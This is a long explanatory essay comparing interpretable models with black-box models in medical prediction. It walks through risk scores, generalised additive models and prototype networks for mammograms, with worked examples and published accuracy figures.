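Rudin concedes that replacing black boxes faces serious obstacles. Money is the one with no obvious technical solution. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but few customers would pay for three rules they could memorise. Rudin accepts that some companies might never have developed their products if they had been forced to reveal their models, and suggests paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models that anyone can then use.

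Interpretable models also take more work. CORELS looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, another rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. The number of possible lists is so large that checking them all could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of them and solved the Florida problem in under a minute, but many problems of this kind remain difficult. Developers also need experts in the field to help decide what would count as readable. Many organisations have nobody with the right training, since universities teach deep learning far more often than interpretable modelling.

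Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stronger would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker would let organisations introduce black boxes but require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin says no application encountered so far has needed a complete black box, but even the stronger rule would permit one that was more accurate than any interpretable model. The stronger rule is therefore less absolute than the paper's title, which is an instruction to stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead.

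Mangalam and Kiyono would set more conditions. They imagine two models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five physiological measurements and has a sensitivity of 75%, while the other is a black box with a sensitivity of 85%. Out of 1,000 patients about to have an arrest, the black box would detect 100 more. They don't give the specificity of either model, so the gain might come only from a lower cut-off, with more false alarms as a result. If the gain was real and substantial, they would accept the black box only after developers had systematically tried to build an interpretable alternative and rigorously tested how the black box behaves. Those tests would include changing the inputs, studying the errors and identifying which features drove a particular prediction. For that last test they cite SHAP, one of the methods that Günther and colleagues found uninformative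 for arbitrarily complex models.

Under both of Rudin's rules, a company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to look hard for an interpretable alternative, and a badly built alternative would make the black box look necessary. Rudin notes that researchers already do something similar when they put more effort into tuning their own methods than the baselines. The rules would work better if someone other than the seller built the interpretable model. Regulators would also have to decide what "the same level of performance" means, since a difference in AUC of 0.01 might be unimportant for one disease but lead to deaths in a large screening programme for another.

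## Interpretable models for patient records

The size of any accuracy gap depends on which readable model the black box is compared with. CURB65 is a very short score, and a computer can fit a more detailed but still readable model to the same hospital records. Most work on readable models for patient records uses either scoring systems, which add up whole-number points, or generalised additive models, which add up curves.

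### How a computer learns a points score

Doctors have often chosen points by judgement. A panel of experts picked the variables and points in CHADS2, a score for stroke risk, and only the risk attached to each total came from data. Ustun and Rudin (2019), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, let a computer choose all of it. Like CORELS, their algorithm puts a price, C₀, on extra complexity. It looks for the whole-number points that minimise

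average log-loss + C₀ × number of variables used

Developers can add their own rules, such as a maximum of six variables or a ban on negative points for a known risk factor.

Requiring whole numbers makes the search hard, because the computer can't reduce the error by adjusting the weights in tiny steps. Choosing six variables out of 87, and giving each a nonzero number of points from −5 to 5, allows about 500 trillion scores. The algorithm replaces the loss with a simpler function that never exceeds it. If the simpler function is higher throughout a group of scores than the loss of the best score found so far, the algorithm discards the group. Once no candidates remain, it has proved that its score is the best one that obeys the rules. If that score is still inaccurate, the developers know that their rules were too strict and that a longer search would not have helped.

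Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital to use the method to predict seizures in intensive care. After a brain injury, patients can have seizures with no outward sign, so hospitals monitor them with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Hospitals don't have enough monitors for everyone. The team used 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals to build a score called 2HELPS2B. Each recording had 87 variables, and the score uses six of them. The last column of the table scores an invented patient.

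| Finding | Points | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern that repeats more than twice a second | 1 | 0 |
| Epileptiform discharges (spikes or sharp waves linked to epilepsy) | 1 | 1 |
| Any of three named patterns, such as periodic discharges on one side of the brain | 1 | 1 |
| A pattern with fast or sharp activity on top of it | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 | 0 |
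| **Total** | | **3** |

The formula for her risk of a seizure in the next 24 hours is

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − 3))

Her total of 3 makes the exponent zero, so the risk is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. A patient with none of the findings has a risk of about 5%. If a later recording from the first patient also contained brief rhythmic discharges, her total would rise to 5 and her risk to 88%. The card lists the risk next to each total, so nobody needs a calculator.

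Ustun and Rudin repeatedly fitted the score to four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. The AUC was 0.819, and predicted risks differed from observed ones by 2.7 percentage points on average. Other researchers have since validated the score in patients with critical illness or acute brain injury, according to *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*.

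A more obvious way to get whole numbers is to fit an ordinary regression and round the weights. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 become 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three variables vanish and the strongest counts no more than the next two. When Ustun and Rudin compared methods on 41,188 marketing calls, allowing at most five variables, the rounded score had an AUC of 0.574 and the directly optimised one reached 0.760. Anyone who had tried only rounding would have concluded that making a model readable makes its predictions much worse.

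Liu and colleagues also found a way to make the points less coarse. In 2HELPS2B, each point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, about 2.7. FasterRisk divides the total by a fitted number before converting it to a probability, and in one of its scores for breast lesions each point multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. The user still adds up small whole numbers. FasterRisk runs in minutes on a laptop and produces many good scores to choose from. Work on this continues, for instance in Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), *Learning Interpretable Point-Based Clinical Risk Scores via Direct Optimization*.

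### Curves in place of points

A points score has to cut age into bands, so a patient's risk jumps on certain birthdays. A generalised additive model, or GAM, uses a smooth or finely stepped curve instead:

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

If the predicted outcome is death, y is 1 for a patient who dies and 0 for one who survives, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g turns p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so the model can add any contributions and the probability will still be between 0 and 1. β0 is the baseline. Each fj is a curve that gives the amount to add for one variable, such as age. Each fij gives the amount to add for a pair of variables, and people can view it as a heat map.

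Caruana, Lou and colleagues call the version with pairs a GA2M in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairs, which is a severe restriction. Rudin writes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that she knows of no healthcare model in which a straight line for age would be appropriate.

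Caruana and colleagues fitted the curves with small decision trees, most of which used a single variable. The computer added trees one at a time, each correcting some of the error left by the others, then summed all the trees for a variable into one curve. They repeated this on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, using the spread between resamples for error bars. Finally, the computer checked which pairs of variables could explain the remaining error. For the pneumonia data, it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all.

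In that model, the age curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50. It then rises slowly, crosses zero at around 70, reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, and levels off. If the baseline risk is 10% (−2.2 in log-odds) and a patient's other terms cancel out, the total is about −2.47 at age 40, a risk of 8%, and −1.85 at age 86, a risk of 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of death by 2.7 or more, so a clinician can see at a glance that a very high fever raises the predicted risk more than any difference in age.

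The clinician can also see patterns that have little to do with biology. Risk jumps slightly at 67, and Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's health insurance or their willingness to seek care early. The heart rate curve looked strange because whoever compiled the data had entered zero for any rate that was normal or unmeasured, a problem that a good AUC would not have revealed. As a result, 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, and none had one between 40 and 120.

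An expert can easily edit the model by redrawing a curve by hand or setting it to zero everywhere. Caruana and colleagues shift each curve to average zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't raise or lower predictions overall.

### How asthma came to look protective

Caruana's interest in editing goes back to a project in the mid-1990s, in which several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher.

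The team also tried a method that learns if-then rules. One rule it learned was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was real. Doctors considered these patients at high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The data recorded who had asthma and who died, but not what would have happened without intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthma patients who were surviving only because they were admitted.

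The networks had almost certainly also learned that asthma lowered risk. The team could have corrected the asthma problem, for example by removing that variable or retraining without those patients, but nobody knew what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which would have made pregnancy look protective too. The team therefore chose logistic regression. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could find the weight and change it.

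Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on one of the original datasets. The model again learned that asthma lowered the risk, and they proposed setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for similar reasons, but they wanted to investigate before changing those terms. In a talk for the AAAS, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said the team now believed that the 1990s network had learned misleading effects for chest pain and heart disease too. No one had noticed because the rule-based method had produced no rules about them. The team was therefore probably right to be cautious about the network.

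The readable model made the problem visible, but it could not be used to work out the correct asthma effect, because the data contain few patients with asthma and pneumonia who went without aggressive care. The size of that effect has to come from medical judgement or another study. Clinicians also spotted this error because it contradicted what they knew. If treatment had only made a real risk factor look somewhat weaker, the error would have been much easier to miss.

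Whether the original curve is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, pointed out that the unedited model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict who will die under current care, and that it needs correcting only before doctors use it to choose treatment.

The table gives each model's AUC on the pneumonia data and on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

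| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The GA2M had the highest AUC for pneumonia. A lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put the 1990s network at about 0.86, roughly level with the GA2M. The test set had 4,352 patients, of whom about 470 died, which gives each AUC a standard error of around 0.01. Comparing models on the same patients makes the differences somewhat more certain than that, but they are so small that the order of the top few models could easily be chance.

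Correcting the dangerous pattern in the asthma term would probably lower the model's AUC slightly, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care as those in the training data.

### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Caruana and colleagues found a readable model that was as good as the black boxes. Rudin's argument that this should happen often rests on the Rashomon set of near-best models, which for a given dataset and family of models is

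{f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here L is the average loss, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is how much extra loss the developer will accept. If the best model has a loss of 0.300 and ε is 0.003, every model with a loss of 0.303 or less is in the set.

Suppose that 1% of the models in a complex family are in the Rashomon set, meaning that they predict nearly as well as the best one, and that 500 simple models are scattered through the family as if at random. The chance that all 500 fall outside the set is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) prove a theorem of this kind in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, though they admit that simple models are not really a random sample. Their more realistic version assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it and that models close together have similar losses. A large enough set then contains a complex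 model together with all its neighbours, at least one of which is simple. For example, if a wiggly curve for age predicts well, a smoothed version should do nearly as well.

Rudin's 2025 paper explains why medical records might have large Rashomon sets. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and no model can predict the difference from the records. This noise makes complex models more likely to fit chance patterns, so developers have to use simpler families of models, in which a larger share perform about equally well. Images are less noisy, because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. This is partly why the argument is weaker for images.

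Nobody can verify the conditions in advance. Semenova and colleagues note that the theorem depends on a model's error on the whole population, which developers can only estimate, and that a small Rashomon set neither guarantees nor rules out an accurate simple model. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several algorithms and taking similar results as a sign that the set is large. This test can miss a good readable model. On the readmission data, logistic regression scored 0.03 below boosted trees, which might suggest a small set, but the GA2M matched the trees. In these proofs, a "simple" model is one from a smaller mathematical family, and a doctor might not find every such model readable.

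Models with the same average accuracy can also disagree about individual patients. Liu and colleagues present two scores for estimating the chance that a breast lesion is cancer. Both were fitted to the same data, and their test AUCs are 0.853 and 0.859. Suppose a woman of 65 has an oval lesion with none of the other listed features. The first score subtracts 2 points for the oval shape and adds 3 for being over 60, so her total is 1, which means a risk of 42%. The second ignores oval shapes and adds 1 point for being over 45 and 3 for being over 60. Her total is then 4, which means a risk of 58%, and her doctor can't tell from the overall results which estimate to believe.

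*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports earlier findings that conflicts between equally accurate models are most pronounced near a decision cut-off and disproportionately affect people from minority groups. One remedy is to run several equally good models and send the patients on whom they disagree to a human. This removed the measurable disagreement in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025). The problem affects black boxes just as much, so it is no reason to prefer them. But replacing a black box with an equally accurate interpretable model will change some patients' care, and a hospital should check which patients are affected.

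### How much accuracy readable models lose

Caruana and colleagues ran a harder test on hospital readmission data, with 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 variables. The interpretable model, a GA2M, and the boosted trees both had an AUC of 0.78. This fits Rudin's claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth for tables of meaningful variables, but only if the interpretable model is flexible, since logistic regression scored 0.03 lower.

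Points scores are less flexible. In *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023) extended FasterRisk to predict deaths in intensive care. They trained their scores on 30,238 patients in the public database MIMIC-III and tested them on another, eICU, alongside scores that hospitals already use.

| Score | Variables | AUC in eICU |
|---|---|---|
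| OASIS | 10 | 0.805 |
| New score | 10 | 0.844 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.844 |
| New score | 15 | 0.859 |
| APACHE IV | 142 | 0.871 |
| New score | 40 | 0.864 |

The new scores clearly improve on the older short ones. They were also better calibrated than SAPS II, which predicted almost twice as many deaths as occurred. The table doesn't compare them with any black box, however. When Zhu and colleagues compared their method with machine learning on MIMIC-III, random forests had the highest AUC. Their paper describes the new scores as "on par" with black boxes, and emphasises that a random forest needs about a million parameters while the scores need at most 82.

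Shorter scores predict less accurately. On MIMIC-III, the new scores had an AUC of 0.813 with 10 variables, 0.836 with 15 and 0.858 with 40. A nurse could add up the 10-variable score by hand, but the 40-variable one really needs a computer, even though it would fit on a page. The accuracy lost by shortening a readable model is larger than most of the differences between readable models and black boxes.

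Rudin co-wrote the papers on 2HELPS2B, FasterRisk and the intensive care scores, so reviews of many studies are a useful check on their results. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discusses the best-known review, by Christodoulou and colleagues (2019). That review pooled 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias and found that machine learning had no advantage in AUC over logistic regression.

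That is strong evidence against a general trade-off on clinical tables, but it has gaps. Of the 71 studies in the review, 56 did not report calibration, and only one reported clinical utility, which weighs the benefit of correct predictions against the harm of false alarms. More than half didn't clearly describe model tuning, so some of the machine learning may have been done poorly. An average difference of zero is also compatible with large differences on particular tasks, such as the network's 0.09 lead over logistic regression on the 1990s pneumonia dataset.

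Hu and colleagues think clinical tables tend to favour logistic regression because the data are usually noisy, with modest numbers of patients, few variables and effects that are close to linear. They cite a study in which random forests could need more than 20 times as many events per variable as regression to perform stably. Regression also needs enough data, and a 2023 review found that 73% of clinical regression models came from samples smaller than the recommended minimum. Refitting such a model to a new sample of the same size can produce a very different risk estimate for the same patient, even if both versions are easy to read.

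Tabular foundation models are a newer challenge because they are designed for small datasets. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of past patients and a new patient's record, it predicts the new patient's outcome without further training. Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that it outperformed carefully tuned boosted trees on tables with up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN is a black box because each prediction depends on a large network and on every row in the table.

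This is some evidence against Rudin's statement, made later the same year, that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. But Hollmann and colleagues used benchmarks from many fields, while the Rashomon argument concerns noisy outcomes in particular. A model that beats boosted trees on average may still not beat a GA2M at predicting deaths from pneumonia. The most informative comparison would test Hollmann and colleagues' model and a GA2M on the same patients and measure calibration as well as AUC.

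### How people can misread a readable model

Inputs that rise and fall together are a common source of mistakes. The pneumonia data include urea and creatinine, two blood substances that tend to rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose, to simplify, that rescaling makes them almost equal in every patient. A model that adds 0.4 × urea will then make nearly the same predictions as one that adds 0.9 × creatinine and subtracts 0.5 × urea. A doctor reading the second model could conclude that high urea protects people. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that models in the same Rashomon set often conflict in this way about which inputs matter. A sparse score usually avoids strange signs by keeping only one of the two variables, but readers may then assume the other is irrelevant.

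Correlation also complicates editing. If developers delete the asthma column and retrain the model, columns for correlated symptoms, such as wheezing, can take over part of its effect. Setting the asthma curve to zero after training avoids this, but doesn't remove any part of the effect that other curves already captured during training.

Models with many variables have a different problem. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, which nobody will read, so Caruana and colleagues display the six that raise a given patient's risk most. For one patient, whose predicted risk was 93%, these terms mainly described frequent hospital stays and together added about 1.5 to the log-odds. Raising the risk from the baseline of 9% to 93% takes almost 5. Each displayed number is exactly what the model added, but more than two-thirds of the increase came from terms that weren't displayed.

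In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) doubts that simple model forms are feasible in medicine and prefers networks with some readable parts. Grote argues that models outperform clinicians by the widest margins on tasks such as predicting kidney failure from health records, where people struggle to combine so many relevant predictors. The readmission result is some evidence against this doubt, since an additive model handled thousands of variables without losing accuracy. But people can read a model of that size only one piece at a time.

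The easiest mistake in reading these models is to assume that a curve shows cause and effect. In the readmission model, people with 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year have a lower risk of returning to hospital. Many of them are dialysis patients who come in once or twice a week for regular care, and extra appointments would not necessarily protect other people. Similarly, the pneumonia model predicts a lower risk of death for patients who had no urea test. Doctors had probably skipped the test because those patients looked well, so skipping it for more patients would not reduce deaths.

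## Interpretable networks for images and signals

Interpretable models for patient records work because every input has a meaning. A doctor can look at a curve relating age to the risk of death and judge whether it makes sense. The pixels in a chest X-ray have no such fixed meaning. The same pixel might show rib in one patient and lung in the next, and its brightness would change if the patient stood two centimetres to the left. A developer could fit a curve relating that brightness to the risk of death, but nobody could judge whether it made sense.

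An image gets its meaning from the arrangement of many pixels. Spicules, the thin lines that radiate from some breast cancers, can appear in any position, at any angle and against a bright or dark background. Something has to extract features like these from the pixels before an interpretable model can weigh them. Signals pose the same problem, since a single voltage reading from an EEG means as little as a single pixel. The 2HELPS2B score avoids this problem because a trained person finds the patterns in the recording. Most interpretable models for images use a deep network to extract the features and restrict the steps that follow.

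### Comparing parts of an image with learned examples

A prototype network classifies an image by measuring how closely parts of it resemble examples from its training data. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built one for breast masses that radiologists had already found on mammograms. The model first predicts what the edge of the mass, its margin, looks like. A circumscribed margin is sharply defined and usually benign, an indistinct one is blurred, and a spiculated one has spicules and often means cancer. The prediction takes six steps:

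1. The model receives a crop of the mammogram containing the mass and some surrounding tissue.
2. The early layers of VGG-16, a standard image network, convert the crop into a grid of 14 × 14 cells. Each cell holds 512 numbers that describe part of the image.
3. The model compares all 196 cells with 11 prototypes: four circumscribed, three indistinct and four spiculated. Each prototype is a list of 512 numbers taken from a patch of a real training image. If d is the squared distance between a cell and a prototype, their similarity is log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The similarity is 0.69 when d is 1 and only 0.11 when d is 9.
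4. For each prototype, the model averages the nine highest similarities.
5. It combines the 11 averages in weighted sums to get one score for each type of margin.
6. It converts the three margin scores into a probability of cancer.

The last step is short enough to write out:

malignancy score = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−((malignancy score − 155) / 100))

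Suppose a mass scores −5 for circumscribed, −4 for indistinct and 20 for spiculated. These scores contribute 80, 40 and 120 points to its malignancy score, for a total of 240, and the probability of cancer is 70%. If the circumscribed score were 5 instead of −5, the probability would be 32%. A radiologist who doubts the 70% can look at each spiculated prototype beside the area that matched it and see how much that match added.

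Barnett and colleagues began with an existing design, ProtoPNet. It did well on their validation images, but its similarity maps showed that it was using parts of the image unrelated to the margin. The interpretable design had not stopped the network from learning a shortcut, but it did help the researchers notice it. They then asked a radiologist to mark the relevant part of the margin on 30 images, and added a training penalty for prototypes that responded strongly elsewhere. Other training terms pull each image towards a prototype of its own margin type and away from prototypes of other types.

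The table gives the results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns cover the 5% of pixels that each model's map highlights most strongly. They give the share inside the mass and the share on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked. VGG-16 is the black box, and its maps come from Grad-CAM.

| | AUC for margin type | AUC for cancer | Inside the mass | On the marked margin |
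|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 (0.905–0.996) | 0.84 (0.74–0.94) | 94% | 41% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 (0.848–0.974) | not given | 51% | 24% |
| VGG-16 | 0.947 (0.898–0.996) | 0.87 (0.82–0.93) | 45% | 21% |
| Radiologists | not given | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) | not given | not given |

IAIA-BL matched the black box at classifying mass margins. However, the test had only 78 images, so a real loss of several hundredths in AUC could have gone unnoticed. Barnett and colleagues also left out 620 of their 1,136 images, mostly because other tissue obscured the margin, so the result applies only to masses with a margin that a radiologist could classify. They favoured the black box in one respect, by picking the version of VGG-16 that had done best on the test images.

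For predicting cancer itself, the black box scored 0.03 higher, well within the uncertainty. Barnett and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 may have estimated the woman's age from the density of the surrounding tissue. Age does predict cancer, so this would not make the prediction wrong, but a radiologist who already knew the patient's age might count it twice. They also point out that doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of cancer. A prediction of 95% instead of 5% would not change that recommendation, so they wanted the model to describe the margin as well.

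Prototype networks also work on signals, and researchers have tested one for EEG with the people who read the recordings.

### Predicting named findings before the diagnosis

The last step of IAIA-BL can use only the three margin scores. This makes IAIA-BL a small example of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named findings and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone. A model for skin cancer might estimate whether a mole is asymmetrical, has an irregular border and contains several colours, then add up the weighted estimates. Training usually requires labels for the diagnosis and every finding in every image. According to *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025), researchers have built such models for white blood cells, skin disease, disease at the back of the eye and chest disease.

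A doctor who disagrees with a finding can change it and see the new prediction, much as a doctor can take away the point for confusion in CURB65. This should be a major advantage over a heat map, which offers nothing to correct. Doctors would most need to correct the model when the images differ from the training data, but the same paper reports that corrections in these cases often need specialist knowledge and don't consistently improve the predictions.

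Concept models also tend to lose accuracy. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a frequent drop relative to unrestricted networks, across images in general. The likely reason is simple. If something in the image predicts the disease but isn't on the list of findings, the model has to throw it away. Developers have tried two main remedies:

- **A side channel.** Extra units with no names carry information around the findings to the final step. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe this as giving up some fidelity to gain capability. A doctor could read every named finding and still not know why the model predicted cancer.
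- **A black-box teacher.** The concept model learns to imitate the predictions of an unrestricted network, while every prediction still passes through the named findings. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* recommends this. But *AnyBottle* (2026), which also trains a concept model to match a black box, warns that the copy may reproduce the teacher's shortcuts instead of exposing them.

Using a teacher seems the better remedy because the final step stays readable, but a hospital would then have to test the copy for shortcuts as carefully as it would have tested the original.

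*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also aims to make findings easier to verify. It ties each finding to a region of the image, so a doctor can see where the model detected the irregular border. On medical imaging benchmarks, the model was about as accurate as standard concept models, so showing the location seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all. But standard concept models are often less accurate than black boxes, so this result is not evidence that the gap has closed.

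### AsymMirai and the black box it came from

The best evidence on the trade-off for medical images comes from a much larger study, *AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024), which tested a simplified model against Mirai, a leading black box. Mirai is a deep network that uses a screening mammogram to estimate a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer, including cancers not yet visible. According to the study, Mirai outperforms the standard risk models that doctors use, but no one knew how it worked.

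When researchers replaced the images of one breast with a mirror image of the other, Mirai consistently predicted a low risk, even for women with visible lesions. Mirai was evidently relying on differences between the two breasts. The researchers learned this about a black box without a heat map, by changing the input and observing the output.

Donnelly and colleagues then built AsymMirai, a model that uses only the differences between the two breasts. A screening examination has four images, two of each breast from matching angles. AsymMirai passes all four through the same early layers as Mirai, which turn each image into a grid of features. Mirai sends these features to a transformer, a complex network that can combine them in almost any way. AsymMirai instead subtracts the features of one breast from those at the matching place in the other. It finds the window with the largest difference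 for each angle, then averages the two differences to get the risk score. The software draws the windows as red boxes on the mammogram.

The study used 210,067 mammograms from 81,824 patients screened between 2013 and 2020, including the data for training AsymMirai. The AUCs come from a separate group with enough follow-up. RSNA's *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer* (2024) reports that this group had 16,314 patients for the one-year comparison and 5,419 for the five-year one.

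| Risk of cancer within | Mirai's AUC | AsymMirai's AUC | P value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | 0.79 (0.73–0.85) | 0.002 |
| 5 years | 0.71 (0.68–0.74) | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | less than 0.001 |

The 95% intervals overlap, but both models scored the same women, so the P values are the better test of the gap. They make chance an unlikely explanation.

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that local differences between the breasts "approximated the predictive power of Mirai" and were a key to its reasoning. The first claim is generous, given AsymMirai's consistent loss of 0.05. The mirror experiment supports the second claim well, but differences between the breasts are only part of what Mirai uses. The correlation between the two models' scores was about 0.7, so AsymMirai accounts for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores. When the two models disagree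 about a woman, AsymMirai can't be used to explain what Mirai did.

The red boxes did help the researchers understand mistakes. They describe three women without cancer whom AsymMirai rated at moderate or high risk. One had breast implants, and a technician had left the implant out of one image. Another was badly positioned, and the third had harmless calcium deposits. In each case the box pointed to the cause, which made the mistake easier to catch. Mirai, the black box, avoided the first mistake by giving the woman with implants a low risk, in the 20th percentile, but it put the other two in the 84th and 95th, with nothing to indicate why.

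Among 183 women for whom the box stayed in nearly the same place from one examination to the next, AsymMirai had an AUC of 0.92 (0.86–0.97) for cancer within three years. This is promising, since a doctor could use the position of the box to judge when to rely on the score. But the researchers chose this group after seeing the data, and it contained few cancers, so another hospital would need to repeat the analysis before anyone acted on it.

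### What a gap of 0.05 would mean in screening

AUC is hard to translate into patients, so it helps to fix a cut-off. Suppose a screening programme offers extra imaging to the women with the highest scores, and sets the cut-off so that 10% of the women who will not get cancer receive it unnecessarily. If the scores of women with and without future cancer follow bell curves of equal width, the AUCs imply roughly these results:

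| Out of 1,000 women who will develop cancer | Mirai flags | AsymMirai flags |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 550 | 440 |
| Within 5 years | 310 | 240 |

AsymMirai would miss about 110 more women in the first row and 70 more in the second. The programme could lower AsymMirai's cut-off to make up the difference at five years, but it would then flag about 14% of the healthy women instead of 10%, or around 4,000 more women in every 100,000.

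These women would still have their usual mammograms, so a missed flag means losing a chance of earlier detection but not necessarily missing the cancer. The one-year figures also need caution, because some of those cancers were probably already present and neither model is meant for diagnosis. Even so, the difference is large enough to matter in a national programme. To outweigh it, radiologists would have to use the red boxes to correct many of AsymMirai's errors. The study tested the models alone, so it doesn't show whether radiologists would do this.

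Rudin was one of the two senior researchers on AsymMirai and also worked on IAIA-BL. Both studies come from a group that wants interpretable models to succeed, which makes the gap they found more credible. Even under Rudin's stronger rule, a hospital could keep using Mirai, because AsymMirai is less accurate.

A trade-off therefore looks more likely for images than for tables of patient data, where flexible readable models often match the best black boxes. It also looks fairly small, at 0.05 in the large study and between 0 and 0.03 in the small one. Neither result is an upper limit for readable models. AsymMirai relies on a single kind of evidence, and a model that combined that evidence with other readable features might recover some of the loss.

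### How much of these models can people read?

IAIA-BL and AsymMirai both begin with a deep network, so by a strict standard they are black boxes with a readable final stage. People can follow the arithmetic from the similarity scores or the differences onwards, but nobody can say why the early layers describe a patch of tissue with the numbers they do.

AsymMirai's AUC for cancer within three years was 0.73 in White women and 0.63 in African American women, and Mirai had a similar gap (0.77 and 0.69). Donnelly and colleagues attribute AsymMirai's gap to the early layers it took from Mirai, because less than 4% of Mirai's training data came from African American patients. Anyone can see how AsymMirai subtracts one breast's features from the other's, but the researchers had to test the model to learn that those features work less well for some women.

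Another problem with prototypes is that two patches can be close together in the network's 512-number representation without looking alike to a doctor. The network might match them because both contain spicules, or because both are bright and slightly blurred. The display shows the patches side by side without identifying the property that matched them, so the doctor has to guess and will naturally assume it is the medically interesting one.

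The patches can also mislead. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) explains that each cell in a deep network's grid draws on a large area of the image, which overlaps with the areas for neighbouring cells. The similarity score may therefore depend on pixels outside the box that the doctor sees. Even IAIA-BL's maps, which stayed inside the mass much better than Grad-CAM's, had 59% of their highlighted pixels outside the part of the margin that the radiologist considered relevant.

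Doctors do not always find the prototypes convincing. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), a radiologist rated a ProtoPNet's prototypes for benign and malignant masses and found about 88% of the malignant ones acceptable, but only 50% of the benign ones. One radiologist's opinion is limited evidence, but if half of the prototypes for a class show generic tissue, pointing to them does little to justify a diagnosis.

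Prototype networks still have an advantage over ordinary networks, because a developer who sees a bad prototype can delete it. Le and colleagues describe prototypes that had learned text markers on X-rays or coloured objects on the skin, and a method called PIP-Net that lets developers set the weight of such a prototype to zero. Deleting prototypes can have little effect on performance. When Barnett and colleagues cut theirs from 15 to 11, the AUC for margin type fell by 0.004.

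Few researchers check whether these explanations are faithful. One check is to cover the region that supposedly matched a prototype and see whether the prediction changes as it should. Le and colleagues surveyed 101 of the main papers on prototypes in medical imaging, covering work up to November 2026. Only 26 of the papers described models that offered explanations based on parts of images or on past cases, and only four of those 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful. The rest used prototypes for other purposes, such as learning from small datasets, so the word "prototype" in a paper's title doesn't guarantee that its model is interpretable.

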